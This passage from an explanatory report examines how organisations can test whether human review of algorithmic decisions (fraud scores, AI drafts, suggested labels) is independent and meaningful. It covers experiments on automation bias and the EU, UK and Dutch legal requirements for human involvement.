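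Having people decide first is hardest to do where the algorithm decides which cases a person reads at all, or where a patient may deteriorate while the doctor fills in a form. A fraud department that receives 10,000 claims and has staff to read 500 can't review the other 9,500 without the algorithm, so it can test only a random sample of them. An emergency department can run the comparison on closed cases so that no patient has to wait.

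## Other ways to keep human judgement independent, and how to review text

Having assessors decide every case before they see the algorithm's output is impractical when it takes as much work as not using the algorithm, as it would for the fraud department with 10,000 claims and enough staff to read 500. It is also impractical when the output is a long text, such as a twelve-page report on a family's circumstances. Nobody would write a second report just to compare it with a language model's draft, and two reports by equally good writers would differ in hundreds of ways that don't matter.

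When only a random sample of cases is tested, staff still review all the others with the output in view. Designers have tried several ways to protect judgement in those cases too, but most don't provide something the test needs, usually the unaided decision. For example, showing the output only on request or after a delay doesn't make the assessor commit to an answer first.

### Partial explanations

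A designer can show the output but explain it only partly, so that the assessor has to work out the rest. For example, if two changes of address within three months raised a fraud score, the designer might show the benefits officer the score of 87 but point her only to the address history, leaving her to find out what is unusual about it.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and colleagues, reports two experiments with such explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short passages. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they had a partial explanation than when they had none, and least when they had a full one.

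The gap in the explanation therefore doesn't seem to be what helps. Someone who can see every step of a proposed path can add up the distances, and leaving out steps makes that harder. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more from the explanations. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) lists such differences between users among the challenges for designs that prompt people to reason for themselves.

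On this evidence, an office that can give a full explanation has no reason to hold part of it back. Neither a full nor a partial explanation is much use as a test, because the officer sees the score before forming a view.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

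Miller argues that decision support should work like Prudence. The benefits officer might enter "undeclared income" as a possible reason for a household's irregular deposits, and the tool would list the facts for and against it. She could then do the same for "seasonal work" or "help from relatives", and the tool would not show a score that she could copy.

The argument draws on research into how experts decide. They tend to narrow a problem to a few likely options by intuition, then look for evidence about each. Good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. A recommendation fixes their attention on one option. Its explanation also covers why the software chose a diagnosis, when a doctor mainly wants to know what is causing the symptoms. Miller warns against designs that try to suppress intuition, citing a study in which intuitive diagnosis outperformed step-by-step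 hypothesis testing in gastroenterology.

Miller's proposal rests on an argument rather than an experiment, and an audience's preference for Prudence doesn't show that people would make better decisions with her help. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person responsible has time to explore, which excludes the 10,000 claims.

A list of evidence can also amount to a recommendation. If the tool shows seven facts that suggest fraud and one that doesn't, the officer can work out the implied recommendation by counting. If she chooses which possibilities to examine, she may ask only about the one she already favours, much as most psychologists chose information that would support their leading diagnosis.

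The office could still make a comparison by calculating a score and never showing it. But if the same algorithm selects the evidence, that selection may steer her towards the score, so the office should expect less disagreement than in an unaided batch.

### Independent answers and a tiebreaker

If staff already read every case, an organisation can keep their answers independent by not letting anyone revise them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call their version the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

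The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The researchers simulated the confirmation tree using answers that people had given without AI. For each case, they tried every possible pair of first and second person and counted how often the procedure would have produced the right answer.

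The procedure beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). In the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people recorded their own answers before they received the advice, so there the procedure also beat decision-first review.

The advantage comes from the disagreements, which made up about a third of cases.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | People who saw the AI's advice | Independent tiebreakers |
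|---|---|---|
| AI right: adopted or agreed with its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

For the people who saw advice, these figures are correct switching and correct retention. They add up to 114%, and the tiebreakers' figures to 118%, against about 100% for choices made at random, so the tiebreakers were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. The tiebreakers' own accuracy in those cases was about the same:

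0.62 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0.47 = 62%

On these averages, an organisation could have done as well by accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement, although the procedure did beat the AI alone on some datasets. But a tiebreaker does not reliably catch the AI's mistakes. The procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. In several experiments, deciding first improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced it when the AI was right. An organisation that is mainly concerned about the AI's errors may therefore prefer decision-first review, even if the confirmation tree gets more cases right overall.

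Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the procedure's accuracy. If each person is right with probability *h*, the algorithm is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the algorithm are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and where only the algorithm is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. With the accuracies from the benefits office's 400-file test, 77.5% and 82.5%, the result is 89%.

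That is optimistic, because the officers and the algorithm made the same mistake in 30 files, and the procedure accepts those wrong answers without another reader. The tiebreaker sees only the 100 disputed files. The officers got 65 of those right when they could revise their own answers, so she would need to get at least 66 right to improve on decision-first review.

The results depend heavily on who the tiebreaker is. For the least accurate third of people, a tiebreaker from the most accurate third gave results 17 points better than AI advice, while one from the least accurate third gave results slightly worse than advice. Explained AI advice also beat the procedure in three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and a tiebreaker was little better than chance.

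The procedure gives the office an unaided decision in every case, so it can calculate the unaided disagreement rate without a special test. Nobody revises an answer, so there is no switch rate, but the office can report how often the tiebreaker sides with her colleague. She should read the files blind, with undisputed ones mixed in.

All this takes more time than decision-first review. Across the datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. If the benefits office spends 20 minutes on a file, the first readings of 400 files take about 133 hours and the 100 tiebreaks add another 33.

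A formula can replace the tiebreaker. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a regression that combines human and machine answers according to how confident each is. On two forecasting tests, the combination was more accurate than either people or machines alone. The method requires people and machines to make different mistakes and to be more confident when they are more likely to be right, so an officer who is "90% sure" of everything would add little. The method can show that human judgement influences the result, but nobody reviews the combined answer.

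### Dividing the cases

If people can't judge every case unaided, an organisation can give some cases to the algorithm and the rest to people. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who both work on AI in medicine, argued in 2025 for separating the roles of doctors and AI rather than having AI assist with every case. For instance, a hospital might let AI clear routine scans and have radiologists read the difficult ones. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gives the idea some support, because the radiologists in it gained nothing on average from seeing an accurate AI's predictions.

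The radiologists' readings stay independent if no prediction appears on their screens. But no radiologist reads the routine scans, so the hospital can't tell how often one would have disagreed with the AI. If the AI also decides which scans are routine, no radiologist will see a tumour that it misses with high confidence.

Having radiologists read a sample of the scans an AI has cleared restores part of the comparison between their judgement and the AI's. Suppose the AI clears 600 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists read 60 of the 600, mixed with other work so they can't tell which ones the AI cleared. Even if they find nothing wrong in the 60, the AI's error rate among cleared scans could still be as high as 5%, or 30 patients. That would be far too many for a serious cancer, so the hospital would need a much larger sample before relying on the AI to clear scans.

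### Questions about the plan behind a text

Language models often write a plan before a long draft, and a reviewer can check a six-step plan much faster than the draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan make people more critical. They had 214 people review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

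Participants saw the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were for use. What they did next depended on their group:

- 45 people chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- 50 people chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- 59 people answered both sets of questions.
- 60 people answered no questions and clicked "Proceed".

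Everyone then rated readiness again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

People who answered questions about assumptions overlooked fewer errors than people who answered what-if questions. The reported statistics imply a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. This was the only significant difference in overreliance, and neither set of questions did significantly better than the "Proceed" button. The difference between the two sets doesn't establish that the assumption questions reduced overreliance, though Ghosh and colleagues conclude that they reduced it most effectively. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's three reviews as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

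A model in an appendix appears to contradict the main result. It allows for differences between people and tasks, and it puts accuracy at 33% with assumption questions, 42% with both sets, 52% with none and 58% with what-if questions, which reverses the order in the raw data. These figures may be rates of mistakes instead of correct answers, since the model also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although people did worse on them. If so, accuracy would be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, in the same order, and the assumption questions would look better than the button. But the appendix gives conflicting results on whether that difference is significant.

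The evidence on trust is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that someone had reconsidered how much to trust the AI's work. People changed their ratings more often after the assumption questions than after clicking "Proceed", but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between people. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so becoming wrongly confident in a bad draft counts the same as becoming suspicious of it.

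Twelve people also tried the questions while thinking aloud. One of them skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. Prompted by the question about assumptions, this participant went back to the plan and found a step that relied on information that wasn't in the source document. This was useful because such a mistake is easy to miss in fluent prose. But everyone had seen the plan and the draft before any questions appeared, so the experiment contains no unaided judgements to compare with the AI's.

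### Recording a first answer to a text

A reviewer can record a first answer without writing the whole text. Suppose a language model drafts the letters explaining the benefits office's decisions. Before opening a draft, the officer reads the file and fills in five fields: the decision, the amount, the rule that applies, the fact that settles the case, and any circumstance the letter must mention. This might take three minutes on top of the reading. The office then compares her five answers with the draft.

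Forty letters contain 200 fields. If her notes differ from the drafts in 24 of them, the unaided disagreement rate is 12% per field. If those differences are spread across 18 letters, the rate is 45% per letter. The office should report both figures, and should count wrong amounts separately from differences in wording. If she then adopts the draft's version in 18 of the 24 disputed fields, her switch rate is 75%.

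The software must store the draft before it receives her notes, as with any language model's output. But a draft may match all five fields and still describe a telephone call that never took place or address the family insultingly. To find out whether officers catch such problems, the office would need to deliberately add some to drafts.

### Suggested labels and grades

Developers train and test AI models on examples that people have labelled. To save time, they often have a model suggest each label and ask a person to confirm or correct it. If the person accepts a wrong suggestion, the mistake enters the data as a human-approved label, and any model that later makes the same mistake will be marked correct.

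A second labeller may not reveal errors caused by a suggested label, because she sees the same suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, point out that agreement between labellers can overstate quality for this reason. They also cite research showing that errors made with suggested labels are more systematic than errors people make alone. This matters because a model can learn a systematic mistake as if it were a rule, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset.

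Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check emissions figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim that the researchers had prepared but attributed to an AI, for example that a company's emissions in one category were 533 tonnes in 2020. They measured performance on the last seven of ten tables, where four claims were wrong.

Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a claim, while others only had to mark the claim as incorrect. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer claims, both incorrect and correct. They let more errors through, but their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra work seems to have made people reluctant to reject claims. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

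A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three claims were right or wrong. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered an earlier survey, those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct claims.

People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed people's labels. Someone who didn't understand the rules might have chosen the same wrong figure without a suggestion.

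Missed errors also distort measurements of the model. Suppose it is right on a share *a* of items, and reviewers catch a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly reject a share *f* of its right answers. They will report an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

If reviewers catch 31% of any model's mistakes (*c*) and reject 5% of its right answers (*f*), they will report 90% accuracy for a model that is right 80% of the time and 92% for one that is right 90% of the time. The reported difference is the real one multiplied by *c* − *f*, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as less than 3.

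The same problem arises when people grade a chatbot's answers while they can see an automatic grade. *Who Does What?* describes language models used as judges that score answers against set criteria. Developers can check such a judge by comparing its grades with human ones, but the comparison means little if the human graders saw the judge's grades first.

A developer should therefore build an independently labelled set before anyone sees the model's suggestions. A blind panel like the one for benefits files can label, say, 300 randomly chosen items. The developer then keeps the set unchanged and uses it to score both the model and the people who review its suggestions. Beck and colleagues could count missed errors because experts had already labelled their tables. If the model is right on 240 of the 300 items, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 75% to 84%. That interval is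 fairly wide, but the suggestions haven't inflated the accuracy estimate.

People can then label the remaining items with suggestions visible, so the developer keeps most of the time that suggestions save. For open-ended answers, graders can write down what a good answer must contain before they read the model's answer. They should not know which model wrote the answer they are grading.

### Choosing a method

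An organisation that only wants better decisions can compare the methods by accuracy and cost. If it wants evidence of independent judgement, it needs answers that people recorded before seeing the output, which neither partial explanations nor questions about a plan provide. It should then work out how much an unaided answer costs, and whether that answer can take a form that staff can compare with the output.

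| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Staff already read every case in full | Decision-first review, or independent answers with a tiebreaker |
| Reading every case costs too much | Unaided decisions on a random sample |
| The algorithm decides routine cases alone | Blind readings of a random sample of those cases |
| The output is a text that turns on a few points | A record of those points before the draft appears |
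| The output is a text with no comparable first answer | Planted errors, perhaps with questions about the plan as an aid |
| Human labels or grades will be used to test a model | An independently labelled set, made before any suggestions appear |

For some texts, reviewers can't give a useful answer of their own before seeing the algorithm's output. A person asked to review a summary of 300 pages can't first list the main points without reading all 300. Errors planted in the summary can show whether she notices a false statement or a missing warning, but not what she would have considered important if she had read the pages herself.

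## Using the comparison as evidence that human review is meaningful in law

An organisation may want to show a regulator or court the results of these tests as evidence that its human review is meaningful. In the EU, the legal question usually arises under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that legislation authorises. If a benefits officer really reviews each case, the decision falls outside the article.

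A person who only clicks "approve" doesn't change the legal position. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) describes this as a situation where a bank almost always follows the score, so the score is in effect decisive. A Dutch government document published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, explains that a decision that depends mainly on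 such a score is therefore automated even if a human takes the final step.

An officer can agree with a score without depending on it. The comparison shows how often she changes her answer to match the algorithm's, which is evidence of whether she depends on the score, the point that mattered in SCHUFA. However, the court set no percentage, and no court seems to have ruled on evidence of this kind.

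Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force in February 2026. It adds that anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A fraud score is profiling because it uses personal data to predict how someone will behave.

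The consequences of failing the test differ between the two systems. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the UK regulator's view that the reform replaces a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British employer whose managers rubber-stamp scores can often keep the process if it tells candidates about the decisions and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Dutch law largely lifts the ban for public bodies, but not for decisions based on profiling, so a Dutch benefits office couldn't solve the problem by admitting that its fraud decisions were automated.

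The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, the responsible person must be able to understand and critically assess the output and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse it. Article 14 also covers awareness of automation bias. The duty can apply even when a human formally makes the final decision. After the 2026 amendment, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

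### Matching the results to the legal elements

| Legal element | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Whether the officer enters a different answer when the test allows it | Whether her answer takes effect in daily work |
| Competence | With reference answers, how often she keeps right answers and gives up wrong ones | Whether she understands how the algorithm works |
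| Consideration of all relevant factors | Whether her reasons refer to the file, including facts the algorithm lacks | Whether she has time to look for them on an ordinary day |
| Real influence on the outcome | How much of her disagreement survives once she sees the output | Whether she influenced a particular person's case |

Authority to overrule the algorithm is the easiest of these to misjudge, because an officer can disagree freely on closed files, where her answer changes nothing. Advisers in Poland's employment offices had the formal power to change the algorithm's classifications, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so. Those advisers might still have done very well on a batch of files they judged without seeing the algorithm's output.

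To check whether officers have the authority to change decisions, the office has to follow each override until the household receives its decision. Suppose the officers override the algorithm in 25 of 400 live files, but the software sends every override to a team leader, who reverses 15. Only 10 households, or 2.5%, then get a result different from the algorithm's recommendation. The team leader may have had good reasons, so the office should record those too.

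Reviewers with too little time may be unable to use their authority. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each test file could handle 24 files in an eight-hour day. If her normal target is 60, she has only 8 minutes for each. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered alleged overpayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, had this problem. Staff were responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

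Competence includes recognising wrong outputs, which the office can test using reference answers. Under the 2024 advice from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the officer must also know how the automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision. An officer could catch many errors without knowing that the score ignores seasonal income. The manager can check her understanding by asking her to explain which facts the score uses and what a score of 87 does and doesn't mean.

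The EDPS paper, which is not a legal interpretation, uses a stricter definition of meaningful oversight: active involvement that improves decisions. The officers' 25 overrides in the 400-file test are weak evidence that their review improved decisions, but better evidence that it influenced them, since 25 households received a decision the algorithm hadn't recommended.

To show that officers influence decisions, an office needs evidence from the order in which they normally work. In the test, about 25% of their disagreement with the score remained when they decided first, but only 8% when they saw the score first. An office that normally shows the score first can't use the 25% to defend its everyday decisions. It can cite the 8%, which is much weaker evidence, or start having officers decide first.

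The office also has to test the right decision. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, human intervention must come after the automated choice but before the person feels its consequences. A light, routine check doesn't normally affect someone significantly, but automatically storing or sharing a risk label for other uses soon might. If the office sends every fraud score to the housing department overnight, an officer who clears a household the next morning is too late to prevent the department from using the score, however carefully she reads the file.

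### What regulators have found and demanded

A review of automated recruitment by the UK regulator, the ICO, shows why results averaged over all cases can mislead. It covered 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that they were using them to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped hiring managers from relying too much on scores when they had many applications. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, like the manager who only glanced at those marked red.

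Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the tool recommends 200 of them. The manager reads those 200 applications carefully, turns down 40, and rejects the other 800 without reading them. His override rate is 4%, but 800 people received an automated rejection. The ICO expects meaningful involvement in each decision about each candidate. It also says that the work of the specialists who set the tool's weights doesn't count as this involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person.

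No sample can prove that someone properly reviewed every application. The employer can strengthen the inference by drawing test cases from the rejected group and reporting them separately, but a candidate who complains will still want to know what happened to her own application, so the employer also needs a record of that review. A bad test result can be more conclusive. If managers working unaided would interview 80 of 400 low-scoring candidates, but interview none of a comparable 400 when they see the scores, the employer will find it hard to argue that its managers have real influence over rejections.

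The UK regulator does not seem to have published its final guidance on automated decision-making as of December 2026. It published a consultation draft, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence of inconsistent human involvement as one reason for the guidance. Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that the final version would follow in the summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect before 2027.

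Part of the problem at the Dutch tax administration was scale. It had more than 100 selection tools in use, according to *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to a letter of 8 August 2025 from the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The administration reported that over three quarters of the tools had human intervention and nearly 15% had none. For a small number, it didn't know. The authority responded that the administration must assess whether the intervention it had reported was meaningful.

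In its letter, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urgently requested a plan by 1 December 2025, with its response to follow in early 2026. The Ministerie van Financiën agreed to the deadline in *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). This reply also mentions a five-year supervision arrangement that began in April 2024, so the request has more weight than an ordinary letter of advice.

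Comparisons could supply some of the missing evidence with a manageable amount of staff time. If 75 tools have a human reviewer, and staff decide 60 files for each tool without seeing its output, they will read 4,500 files. At 20 minutes a file, that takes 1,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Sixty files are enough to notice substantial disagreement but not to measure it precisely. The administration could start with the tools that pose the greatest risks or affect the most people, as the authority suggested for the whole plan.

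In its March 2025 draft, the Dutch authority suggested comparing staff's unaided decisions with the system's output. The EDPS similarly suggests that, where time allows, organisations ask staff to decide before the system gives its own decision, so that automation bias is easier to detect. Auditors should consider whether staff would do better if they saw the output only after recording their own judgement. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and add safeguards.

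None of these regulators requires a minimum rate of disagreement, and no law, ruling or official guidance appears to set one. A fixed rate would be a bad idea because officers might have to reject correct recommendations to meet it. If officers at the benefits office had to override 5 of every 100 outputs, an officer with two overrides in her first 90 files would need three more in the next ten.

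The largest recent penalty also leaves open how much review is enough. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts were fully automated, so it didn't have to judge whether a hurried or deferential reviewer would have made a difference. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2% of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover. Uber has appealed.

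### Green's case against oversight rules

Green objects that rules of this kind may do harm even when organisations follow them. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore give governments and the public false confidence in faulty or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for bad results to the staff who approved them.

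The SCHUFA ruling, which came after Green's article, narrows this loophole because an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by putting a person at the end of the process. The ruling doesn't address Green's first point. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. Participants tended to prioritise their company's interests. Deciding before seeing the recommendation might not have helped those who already shared the algorithm's bias.

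A good test result could become a new version of the loophole. Suppose the benefits office reports that its officers disagree with the fraud score in 25% of files and often stand by their decisions. That would be evidence of human influence, but it wouldn't show that the office has good reason to treat two changes of address as suspicious. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this kind of weakness at the tax administration, where more than half of the tools used selection criteria that rested on general experience or had no documented basis. It suggested that the administration start with the criteria and the risk of discrimination, and address human intervention later.

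That order is close to what Green proposes. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green wants governments to stop treating human oversight as a remedy for an unsuitable or untrustworthy algorithm, but he doesn't want them to abandon oversight and leave decisions to algorithms.

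Regulators have good reasons to keep human review as well. In its letter to the tax administration, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls it one safeguard against exclusion and discrimination, and connects it with human dignity. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can stop a harmful output before it takes effect, but warns that she can't make up for a defective system. Approval before adoption can't replace her entirely, because a public review may show that a fraud model is suitable in general but can't identify in advance every household with an innocent explanation for an empty address field.

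An office should therefore provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, both before a full launch, as Green proposes, and again once the work has become routine. It could compare officers' unaided decisions with the algorithm's output during a pilot and repeat the test after six months. If officers still disagree with the algorithm after seeing its output in the pilot but no longer do so later, the original approval rests on evidence that is out of date.

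### What a credible record contains

Since the law sets no threshold, the office should write down before the test what result would lead it to act. It might decide, for example, to presume that its process is automated if officers disagree with the score less than a quarter as often when they see it first as when they decide before seeing it. The office would have to defend that figure, but choosing it in advance prevents a manager from lowering the threshold to 5% after seeing a disappointing result of 8%.

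For the benefits office's test, the record might look like this. The last two entries are invented, like the results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | 800 incoming files; a computer randomly assigned half to decision-first review and half to output-first review |
| Hidden information | Score, colour labels and queue order hidden until the first decision was locked; a colleague checked the screen for leaks |
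| Counts | Deciding first: 100 unaided disagreements, 75 switches and 25 overrides. Score first: 8 overrides |
| Uncertainty | Surviving disagreement of 25% (17.5% to 34.3%) when deciding first and 8% (3.9% to 16.2%) with the score first, before allowing for differences between officers |
| Action taken | Officers now decide before seeing the score on every flagged file; the daily target has fallen from 60 files to 20 |
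| Date of repetition | In six months, or earlier if the algorithm, the cut-off or the rules change |

The counts should include files that officers skipped and files that the office left out of the analysis, with reasons. The office should also keep unfavourable results. The GDPR's accountability principle requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, and a regulator has little reason to trust a record that contains only successful tests.

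The entry on action also needs evidence. An instruction to "review scores critically" is easy to issue and may change nothing, but anyone can check whether the office cut the daily target and whether officers' overrides now take effect. Someone outside the team should confirm both changes before the next test. If the office retrains the algorithm before then, it should test sooner, because officers who had learned where the old version went wrong may not recognise the new version's mistakes.
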